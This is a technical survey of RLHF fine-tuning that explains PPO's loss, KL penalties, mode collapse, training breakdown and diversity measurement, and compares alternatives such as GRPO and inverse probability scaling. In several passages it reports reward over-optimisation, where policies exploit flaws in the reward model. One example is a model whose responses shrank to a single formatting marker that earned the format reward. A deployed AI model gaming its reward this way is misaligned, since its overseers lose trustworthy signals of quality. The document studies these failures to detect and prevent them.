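# Alternatives to PPO for RLHF fine-tuning of language models: mode collapse, instability, and control of deviation from the initial policy

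## RLHF, PPO and the terms needed to discuss them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model using people's judgements of its responses. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a second model learns from these comparisons to score responses by predicting which ones people would prefer. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way, and its release in late 2022 made the technique well known.

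For years the usual algorithm for the last step was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which a group at OpenAI published in 2017 and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO works, but Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* that it "may suffer from mode collapse, instability, and poor sample efficiency". Mode collapse means that the model puts nearly all its probability on one or a few outputs where it used to produce many. Instability appears as a sudden drop in reward during a training run that had been going well. Zhu and colleagues proposed a different loss, and other researchers have since proposed more.

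### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

Training runs in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate a much smaller set of good responses. In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the score its responses get from a reward model, rather than to copy text. The reward model is trained on human comparisons, because nobody can write down what makes a response good in a form that a loss function could use directly.

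Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write and rank responses. Supervised fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model 33,000, and the PPO stage another 31,000 with no human labels attached. For each prompt in the reward model's data, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. Every pair in such a ranking contributes a term

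$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

to the reward model's loss. Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response the labeller preferred, $y_l$ the other one, $r$ the score, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A gap of 1 between two scores amounts to a prediction that people will prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing.

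RLHF improved responses enough that labellers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes later pipelines with many more rounds and stages, but the step that optimises a policy against a reward model is still recognisably the same.

### Generating text as a decision problem

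Zhu and colleagues set out the usual way to describe text generation in terms of reinforcement learning's states, actions and rewards. The state $s$ is the text so far, including the prompt and every token already generated. The action $a$ is the next token. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over next tokens. Taking an action appends the token to the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state. The reward is zero until the model emits an end-of-response token or reaches the length limit, when the reward model scores the whole text.

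An RLHF run involves three versions of the policy. The initial policy, $\pi_{\text{init}}$, is the model before reinforcement learning starts, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, is the version that generated the responses in the current training batch. The trained policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the one whose weights $\theta$ the optimiser is changing. All three are identical at the first step. After that, the sampling and trained policies change while the initial policy stays fixed.

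One can also treat the whole response as a single action. Its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues describe their set-up as a bandit (a decision problem with one step), even though they also apply a penalty at every token. The token view suits algorithms that give each token its own credit, and the whole-response view suits those that give every token in a response the same credit.

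On either view, nearly all RLHF implementations leave out discounting, which means giving less weight to later rewards. The score applies to the whole response, and Lambert sees no principled reason to give early tokens less credit for it.

### Value and advantage

A single score at the end of several hundred tokens gives little hint as to which of them helped. Let $R$ be the total reward still to come, with the policy $\pi$ choosing all the remaining tokens. Then

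$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a], \qquad A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s).$$

$V$ is the value of a state, and $A$ is the advantage of a token, which is how much better the response will turn out, on average, if this token comes next than if the policy picks as usual. Suppose a half-written answer has a value of 0.5, and answers that continue with "however" average 0.7. The advantage of "however" is then 0.2. The advantage always averages to zero over the policy's own choices, so raising the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowering the rest is a way to improve on the policy's current average. Policy-gradient algorithms, including PPO, try to do this.

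Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so PPO trains a value network, also called a critic, to predict it. When the prediction changes from one token to the next, the change is itself a rough estimate of the token's advantage:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), in the form given by Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, adds up these residuals with shrinking weights. Without discounting the formula is

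$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \kappa\,\delta_{t+1} + \kappa^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

with $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. (The original paper writes $\lambda$ for $\kappa$. In the formulas that follow, $\lambda$ is the weight on a KL penalty, an unrelated quantity.)

The choice of $\kappa$ can flip the sign of a token's advantage. For example, a three-token response might get a final reward of 1, with the value network predicting 0.5 before the first token, 0.4 before the second and 0.8 before the third. The residuals are then −0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. At $\kappa = 0$ the advantages equal the residuals, so the first token gets −0.1 and looks like a mistake. At $\kappa = 1$ each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token, so the first token gets 0.5 and looks like a good choice. At $\kappa = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models, the first token gets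 0.46.

The choice of $\kappa$ trades bias against noise. Setting $\kappa = 1$ introduces no bias into the gradient, however poor the value network, but the estimate includes the randomness of everything the policy sampled afterwards. Setting $\kappa = 0$ removes most of that randomness, but the estimate is then only as good as the value network. Schulman and colleagues regarded bias as the worse problem, because more samples average out noise but do not reduce bias.

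### Entropy and KL divergence

Entropy measures how spread out a policy's probabilities are:

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a).$$

A policy that gives one of two responses with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325$, using natural logarithms. An even split would have an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes, and a policy that always gave the same response would have an entropy of zero.

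Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

Suppose the initial policy gives each of the two responses a probability of 0.5, and training changes these probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the trained policy from the initial one is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$. The divergence in the other direction is 0.511, so the order of the policies matters.

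The order matters most when the policy collapses completely. If training continues until the policy always gives the first response, the divergence rises only to 0.693 in the original order but grows without limit in the swapped order. RLHF normally penalises the divergence in the original order, which averages over the trained policy's own outputs. The penalty for total collapse onto a response that the initial policy produced half the time is therefore bounded and fairly small.

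### PPO's loss, term by term

PPO alternates between two activities. It samples a batch of responses from the current policy, and then it takes gradient steps on that batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to take several steps per batch in order to get more out of each sample. Doing so with the plain policy gradient, which simply weights each action's log-probability by its advantage, "often leads to destructively large policy updates", they found. Their remedy was the clipped loss, which for a batch of $N$ tokens is

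$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{(s,a)} \min\Big(\rho\,\hat{A},\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}\Big), \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Multiplying by the importance ratio $\rho$ corrects for the mismatch between the sampling policy, which generated the tokens, and the trained policy, whose expected advantage we want to improve. The ratio starts at 1 on every new batch and drifts away with each gradient step.

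The clip range $\varepsilon$, commonly 0.2, limits how much a step can gain by moving the ratio. Suppose the sampling policy gave a token a probability of 0.10. If the token's advantage is positive, the loss favors increases up to 0.12 and is flat after that, so the token contributes no further gradient. If the advantage is negative, the loss is flat below 0.08. The minimum in the formula keeps the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if a token with an advantage of −1 has reached a ratio of 1.5, the two terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The minimum is the unclipped −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the token's probability down. Clipping does not strictly bound the ratio, because updates driven by other tokens can move it into the flat region, where the token's own loss has no gradient to bring it back.

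The original evidence for clipping is strong, but it comes from simulated robot tasks. Schulman and colleagues tested seven of these tasks and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, penalising KL divergence from the sampling policy instead averaged between 0.62 and 0.74, and using neither averaged −0.39. The policy networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each, so these results are a weak guide to language models with billions of parameters.

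In language-model training, the clip may have no effect. Lambert points out that many teams take only one gradient step per batch. The ratio is then 1 at that step, so there is nothing to clip. But training for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models, used four PPO updates per batch for the models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reduced this to one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

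The value network affects the policy's loss through $\hat{A}$. Its own loss is the squared error between its predictions and the returns of the sampled responses. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs with the weights of the reward model. Schulman and colleagues also included an optional entropy bonus, which favours spread-out policies. In total, PPO for language models involves four networks: the policy, a frozen copy of the initial policy, the reward model and the value network.

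The frozen copy serves the KL penalty, which does not appear in the clipped loss at all. PPO implementations for RLHF subtract it from the reward before they estimate advantages, so that each token earns

$$r_t = -\lambda \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the last token also earns the reward model's score. The weight $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient, and the policy from which the penalty measures distance is the reference policy, in this case the initial policy. Take the two-response example again and treat each response as one token, with $\lambda = 0.1$. The response that went from 0.5 to 0.9 loses 0.059 of its reward, and the one that fell from 0.5 to 0.1 gains 0.161. Weighted by how often each occurs, the average penalty is 0.037, which is $\lambda$ times the divergence of 0.368.

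The penalty exists because reward models are imperfect. The reward models trained by Ouyang and colleagues correctly predicted the preferences of labellers whose judgements were not in the training data only 69.6% of the time. An unconstrained policy will drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, so its score rises while the actual quality of its responses falls. This failure is called over-optimisation.

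The clip and the penalty both restrain the policy, but the clip measures change from the policy that sampled the current batch, while the penalty measures distance from the initial policy. The clip therefore restrains how fast the policy changes, and many small clipped updates can still take it far from the initial policy. The penalty restrains that total drift. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the value network has to predict it too, and GAE spreads it back over earlier tokens. Implementations differ in how they estimate the divergence and in whether they adjust $\lambda$ during a run.

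### How practice has moved since 2023

Many pipelines have dropped the value network, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024) and hard to train when only the last token receives a reward (*A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, 2025). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. A response's advantage is its reward minus this mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the response gets the same advantage. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping, but its standard form puts the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward.

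The reward now often comes from an automatic checker, such as a unit test for code or a comparison with a known answer in mathematics. Lambert reports that many of these pipelines switch off the KL penalty, partly because a checker is harder to over-optimise than a learned reward model. Collapse and drift are still problems in this setting. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*, describe large-scale runs that train on off-policy data, meaning responses from older checkpoints, and warn that using importance ratios to correct for the mismatch with the current policy can speed up the loss of entropy. Much of the recent evidence on alternatives to PPO comes from training with checkers, and it should be labelled as such wherever it is applied to RLHF, because results with an exact checker may not carry over to a reward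 model that the policy can exploit.

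## How to recognise mode collapse and instability in a training run

People who say a PPO run collapsed may mean that the policy lost diversity (mode collapse in the strict sense), that it over-optimised the reward model, or that the optimisation broke down, with a sudden fall in reward and a jump in the loss or the KL divergence. One of these failures can cause another, but they have different symptoms. For example, a policy can lose almost all its diversity while its responses remain good, or it can exploit a flaw in the reward model while its wording stays varied.

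| Logged quantity | Loss of diversity | Over-optimisation | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reward | Hides it | Hides it: still rising | Shows it: sudden fall |
| Separate judge, scoring one response at a time | Hides it | Shows it: falls while reward rises | Shows it |
| KL from the initial policy | Hides it | Grounds for suspicion, but no fixed threshold | Jumps, then may fall back |
| Token entropy | Falls, but an average over prompts can hide it | Little use | Often crashes beforehand |
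| Distinct responses per prompt | Shows it | Little use | Little use |
| Success in *k* attempts | Shows it: extra attempts stop helping | Shows it, if the checker is separate from the reward | Falls |
| Response length and gradient norm | Little use | Length may drift | Swings and spikes |

### Breakdown of the optimisation

Breakdown is the easiest of the three to see. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) lists its signs in PPO runs: the model suddenly refuses to answer or stops mid-sentence, the average response gets shorter, and reward drops. Lowering the KL coefficient λ from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as expected from a weaker penalty. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before reaching that reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. Zhu and colleagues also saw sudden reward drops in their PPO runs.

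Warning signs often appear in the training metrics before a run collapses. *Ring-lite* (2025) describes GRPO runs in which response length swung widely from step to step, the gradient norm spiked, and reward then fell and never recovered. Models with more epochs of supervised fine-tuning collapsed earlier. In the *CPGD* (2025) experiments, importance ratios became highly unstable before several methods, including GRPO, collapsed mid-run.

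Shorter responses alone do not show that a run is collapsing or unstable. In *JustRL* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained stably for 4,000 steps while its responses shrank from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000. Its entropy stayed around 1.2 to 1.4, and its reward was noisy but kept rising.

The final value of KL divergence can be misleading on its own. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that was trained in five successive rounds and destroyed by the last. In that round, entropy fell to 0.69 by step 4, and at step 20 a single very large update moved the policy far from the reference policy. From step 21 the policy loss was exactly zero and the gradient norm fell from about 0.15 to 0.003, so the model had stopped learning the task. The KL penalty still worked and pulled the divergence back from 0.74 to 0.055, the lowest final value of all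 five rounds. The divergence was also measured from the preceding policy rather than the original model, so it would have missed drift that built up over the rounds.

Some faults don't show up in the logs. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a one-line error in the GRPO code of TRL, a widely used training library. In one correction term, the error replaced each token's importance ratio with an average over the sequence. The gradients were wrong, but the training loss went down as usual. A contributor found the error by comparing the code with a published specification.

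### Over-optimisation of the reward model

In the same five-round project, average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over the first four rounds, but scores on external tests collapsed after the second. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) reports the same pattern in plain PPO, where the loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses better. Perplexity (how improbable a text is under a model), KL divergence from the reference policy and response length were more informative than loss or reward.

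A smooth run can even be a bad sign. In the *CPGD* experiments, methods that left importance ratios out of the loss avoided the mid-run collapse, but their responses shrank to almost nothing. Some contained only the marker that opens a reasoning section, which was enough to earn the reward for correct formatting.

Scoring responses to held-out prompts shows whether the policy has overfitted its training prompts. *DAPO* (2025) reported such overfitting, finding that final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy. But if the same reward model scores the new responses, it will score the same flaws too highly. Detecting over-optimisation therefore requires a judge that wasn't used in training, such as people, a different model or an exact checker.

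Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can go before quality falls. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of them. PPO then trained a policy against a proxy, in most runs without a KL penalty, while the researchers tracked the gold score. It rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gain in gold score fitted

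$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural) and is back where it started at about 403.

A safe KL limit read off such a curve for one method does not carry over to another. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It used far less KL than PPO for a similar amount of optimisation. Best-of-16, for example, lies only 1.8 nats from the initial policy. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early, in that it did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they warn that this result may depend heavily on hyperparameters.

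*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the curve to methods that train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimisation.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. In their theoretical model, the achievable gain grows as

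$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the divergence allowed. Beyond roughly $\log M$, more divergence buys nothing and risks over-optimisation. The logarithm makes data a slow remedy: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root by only 40%.

They tested the dependence on $M$ over that same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for growth with $\log M$ and 80.3% for growth with $\sqrt{M}$. The data therefore support slow growth more firmly than the formula's square root. The experiments selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy and did not train one. Because PPO uses much more KL, $\log M$ needs to be tested before it is used as a limit for a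 PPO run.

### Loss of diversity

Reward and KL can both look healthy even when a policy has become deterministic. Suppose that, given the prompt "Tell me a joke about coffee", the initial policy tells one good joke 5% of the time, each of 50 other good jokes 0.1% of the time, and weaker jokes the remaining 90%. The reward model gives the 51 good jokes 0.9 and the weaker ones 0.5, so the mean reward starts at 0.54. Run A ends with a policy that always tells the joke that started at 5%, while run B ends with one that picks evenly among the other 50 good jokes.

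Both runs log a mean reward of 0.9 and a KL divergence of $\ln 20$, or 3.0 nats. Run A raised one joke's probability from 0.05 to 1, and run B raised the probability of each of 50 jokes from 0.001 to 0.02. The divergences are equal because both changes are a factor of 20, so the penalised reward is also equal for any value of λ. Sixteen samples would contain one distinct joke in run A and about 14 in run B.

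Entropy on this prompt is zero in run A and 3.9 in run B. But training logs usually average entropy over the whole batch, and one joke prompt among several hundred maths questions barely changes the average. Real models do behave like run A. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five requests for a coffee joke all produced the same pun on "mugged".

Diversity can keep falling after reward levels off. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a 100-node graph. Under a plain policy gradient, its paths kept getting less varied after it had reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, and the reward curve could not have shown this because it was already flat.

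The direct test is to sample repeatedly and compare. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, set a pattern that later studies follow. They drew 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and scored each set in three ways:

- Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) counts different runs of one to five tokens, with a correction for length. It measures variety of wording.
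- Sentence-BERT diversity turns each response into a vector that represents its meaning, and subtracts the average cosine similarity between responses from 1.
- NLI diversity uses a natural language inference model to judge whether sentences from different responses contradict or imply each other. More contradictions mean a higher score.

Per-input diversity is the diversity among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Across-input diversity is measured on a set containing one response from each prompt, and it is low when a policy gives much the same response whatever the prompt. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO that was supposed to find out what each user wanted by asking questions, but asked eight users with quite different preferences the same three questions in the same order.

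Diversity of wording is the least reliable of these measures. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models with openly released checkpoints, through post-training. On a story-writing task, one finished version used more varied words than the base model (pre-training only), with EAD rising from 0.23 to 0.80, but its stories were more similar to each other, with Sentence-BERT diversity falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

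When answers can be checked, the success rate over *k* attempts shows how much the loss of variety hurts performance. On a set of programming problems, the version of Olmo 3 trained to reason at length solved 87.7% at the first attempt, and the version trained to answer directly solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts, the reasoning version solved 95.7% and the direct version 98.2%. Majority voting shows the same effect. On school mathematics problems, voting over 16 answers added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to the reasoning model's, though the reasoning model was already right 93% of the time and had little room to improve.

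### How much RLHF narrows outputs

In the most direct test of PPO, Kirk and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, and compared the supervised model with the same model after PPO at λ = 0.05. The PPO model wrote better summaries, including of news articles unlike its training data. Its summaries of the same input were much less diverse in wording and meaning, though NLI diversity hardly differed. Diversity across inputs fell by less. Best-of-16 sampling with a reward model did not reduce diversity of wording or meaning across inputs, so the reward model alone cannot explain that drop under PPO.

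Kirk and colleagues found that raising λ, which strengthens the pull towards the supervised model, reduced both per-input diversity and performance, although they had expected it to restore some variety. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved diversity in their path-finding task but reduced accuracy somewhat. Their 100-node graph is very different from summarisation, so the language model result deserves more weight here, though it covers only one task and one model family. Early trials on general instructions showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the metrics suit short texts.

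*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) compares the base and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. When each completed "Grace Hopper was" 200 times, the average similarity between completions was 0.16 for the base model and 0.35 for the chat model, whose completions fell into four tight clusters. Entropy over the five most likely next tokens averaged 1.48 bits in the base model and 0.96 in the chat model, out of a possible 2.32. When asked to invent customers, the base model gave ages from under 10 to nearly 70, while the chat model gave only ages between 28 and 35. Mohammadi attributes the differences to RLHF, but the chat model had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

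The problem persists in more recent measurements. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) used prompts for which every option should be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls returned the same option. This study also tested finished models, so it doesn't show which part of training is responsible.

### Which stage of training does the narrowing

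Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity after every training stage in three versions of Olmo 3 that share a base model. Two went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation (DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model), and then reinforcement learning. The third, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The figures are changes in Sentence-BERT diversity, as a percentage of the base model's, averaged over 15 tasks.

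| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss of diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues link the size of that loss to the training data. The Think version was trained on the output of two other models. The Instruct version started from the Think version's supervised checkpoint and regained some diversity by training on more varied sources.

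However, these results do not rule out PPO as a cause of mode collapse. The reinforcement learning stage used a variant of GRPO with automatic checkers and no KL penalty, which differs greatly from PPO with a learned reward model. RL-Zero also kept its variety partly because it remained weak, solving between 50% and 61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

Some of the lost diversity came from incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, less than 10% of the drop in diversity remained on one programming benchmark, about 60% on mathematics and 83% on following precise instructions. On tasks with right answers, this check is therefore needed before attributing a fall in diversity to collapse.

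Studies disagree about which training stage narrows a model's outputs. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the narrowing in Zephyr, an older model with 7 billion parameters, mainly to DPO. The share of questions for which all ten samples fell into one cluster was 0% in the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. But the average number of clusters fell almost as much during DPO (from 8.63 to 8.01) as during supervised fine-tuning (from 9.28 to 8.63), so the evidence that DPO in particular is responsible is weak.

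Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the problem to pre-training. They sampled 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended questions from the collection in *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). Responses from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages made them only slightly more so. They then fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand examples, one of which called time a sandwich. When asked for a metaphor about time, the model still answered "river" in 48% of its responses. But a single example of a metaphor the model already favoured made that metaphor much more frequent. Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies existing preferences but does not introduce new ones. That is a little too strong, since the model could learn an implausible metaphor from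 five to seven copies of it.

The preference data may add to the narrowing as well. Zhang and colleagues propose that annotators favour typical text, and model the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model. The policy that maximises this reward minus a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\lambda}\; \exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\lambda\big).$$

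Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model tells them 60% and 40% of the time. With $\alpha = \lambda = 0.1$, the exponent is 2 and the split becomes 69 to 31. If λ drops to 0.02 and α stays the same, the exponent is 6 and the split becomes 92 to 8. Any algorithm that finds the optimum, including PPO, will produce this narrowing.

To test for the bias, *Verbalized Sampling* used 6,874 pairs of responses that annotators had rated equally correct. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model. But among equally correct responses, the more typical ones may also be clearer, in which case part of $\alpha$ reflects sound judgement rather than bias.

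Narrowing is not universal either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, are more varied than the distribution they should match. In a particular run, only a change from the initial policy's diversity is evidence against the reinforcement learning algorithm, so one has to sample that policy before training starts and repeat the test at each checkpoint with the same prompts, temperature and number of samples.

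## Why PPO moves probability onto a few outputs

PPO narrows a policy partly because it maximises expected reward, as other policy-gradient algorithms do, and partly because of mechanisms specific to PPO. The effect of the objective is easiest to see with one prompt and two completions. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023, posting as TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn) used the prompt "We had a", with a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". The initial policy gives each completion a probability of 0.5.

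### Two completions and no KL penalty

If $p$ is the probability of "wedding", the expected reward is $0.5 + 0.5p$. This is highest at $p = 1$, so the best policy never outputs "party", even though "party" earns half the reward of "wedding". More generally, any finite decision problem has a deterministic optimum, as *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) notes. A KL penalty moves the optimum to a mixture of the two completions, but *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that common settings, such as a weak penalty, still lead to collapse.

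A language model computes a number called a logit for each option and makes the probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The difference between two logits is therefore the log-odds of one option against the other. The policy gradient changes each logit in proportion to the option's probability times its advantage. With a reward gap of $\Delta$ between the completions, the log-odds grow at the rate

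$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = p\,A_{\text{wedding}} - (1-p)\,A_{\text{party}} = 2p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

This is positive for any positive gap and any $p$ between 0 and 1. The table shows the example with exact advantages and a learning rate of 4, chosen so that the first step adds 1 to the log-odds.

| Step | P(wedding) | Log-odds | Advantage of "wedding" | Advantage of "party" | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
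| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.250 | −0.250 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.00 | 0.134 | −0.366 | 0.866 |
| 2 | 0.856 | 1.79 | 0.072 | −0.428 | 0.928 |
| 3 | 0.907 | 2.28 | 0.046 | −0.454 | 0.954 |
| 5 | 0.946 | 2.87 | 0.027 | −0.473 | 0.973 |
| 26 | 0.990 | 4.62 | 0.005 | −0.495 | 0.995 |

The steps get smaller but never stop, and the probability of "wedding" passes 99.9% at about step 250. Between steps 5 and 26, the mean reward rises by only 0.022, while entropy falls from 0.21 to 0.05.

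A smaller reward gap slows the process but does not change its end point. With a gap of 0.05 instead of 0.5, the policy takes about ten times as many steps to reach the same probabilities. GRPO removes this slowdown because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A group split evenly between rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 gets advantages of 1 and −1, the same as a group split evenly between 1 and 0.

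### Collapse among equally good outcomes

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper at the ICML conference, trace collapse to the expected-reward objective itself. For any two outcomes $i$ and $j$, they derive

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i A_i - p_j A_j.$$

The policy samples common outcomes more often and so reinforces them more often, which multiplies each outcome's advantage by that outcome's probability. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal, and that better exploration can only delay it.

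If the prompt has only two completions and their rewards are equal, both advantages are zero and so is the expected update, so the feedback loop needs a third, worse completion. Suppose two good completions have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a reward of 1, and a poor one has a probability of 0.5 and a reward of 0. Both good completions then have the same positive advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update. Solving the equations for this case shows that by the time the poor completion's probability has fallen to 0.01, the good ones have probabilities of 0.82 and 0.17. The split between them has gone from 60:40 to 83:17 although they are equally good, and the gap keeps widening, but more and more slowly.

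The paper also describes the ratio as diverging exponentially, but in the wedding example the odds eventually grow linearly, by 4 per step. The direction of the drift is right, but its speed depends on how much probability the worse outcomes still have.

In a small grid experiment, two outcomes had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and 7 to the other. GRPO found both early in training but still ended up producing the outcome with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus.

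Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability. The logits then stop moving when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so "wedding" would settle at two thirds and "party" at one third. Their implementation, IPS-GRPO, estimates an outcome's probability from its share of the sampled group and sets a minimum for the estimate so that rare outcomes do not get enormous weights.

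They tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles with many valid answers, with a 4-billion-parameter language model. They measured the share of all valid answers that appeared in the trained model's samples.

| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

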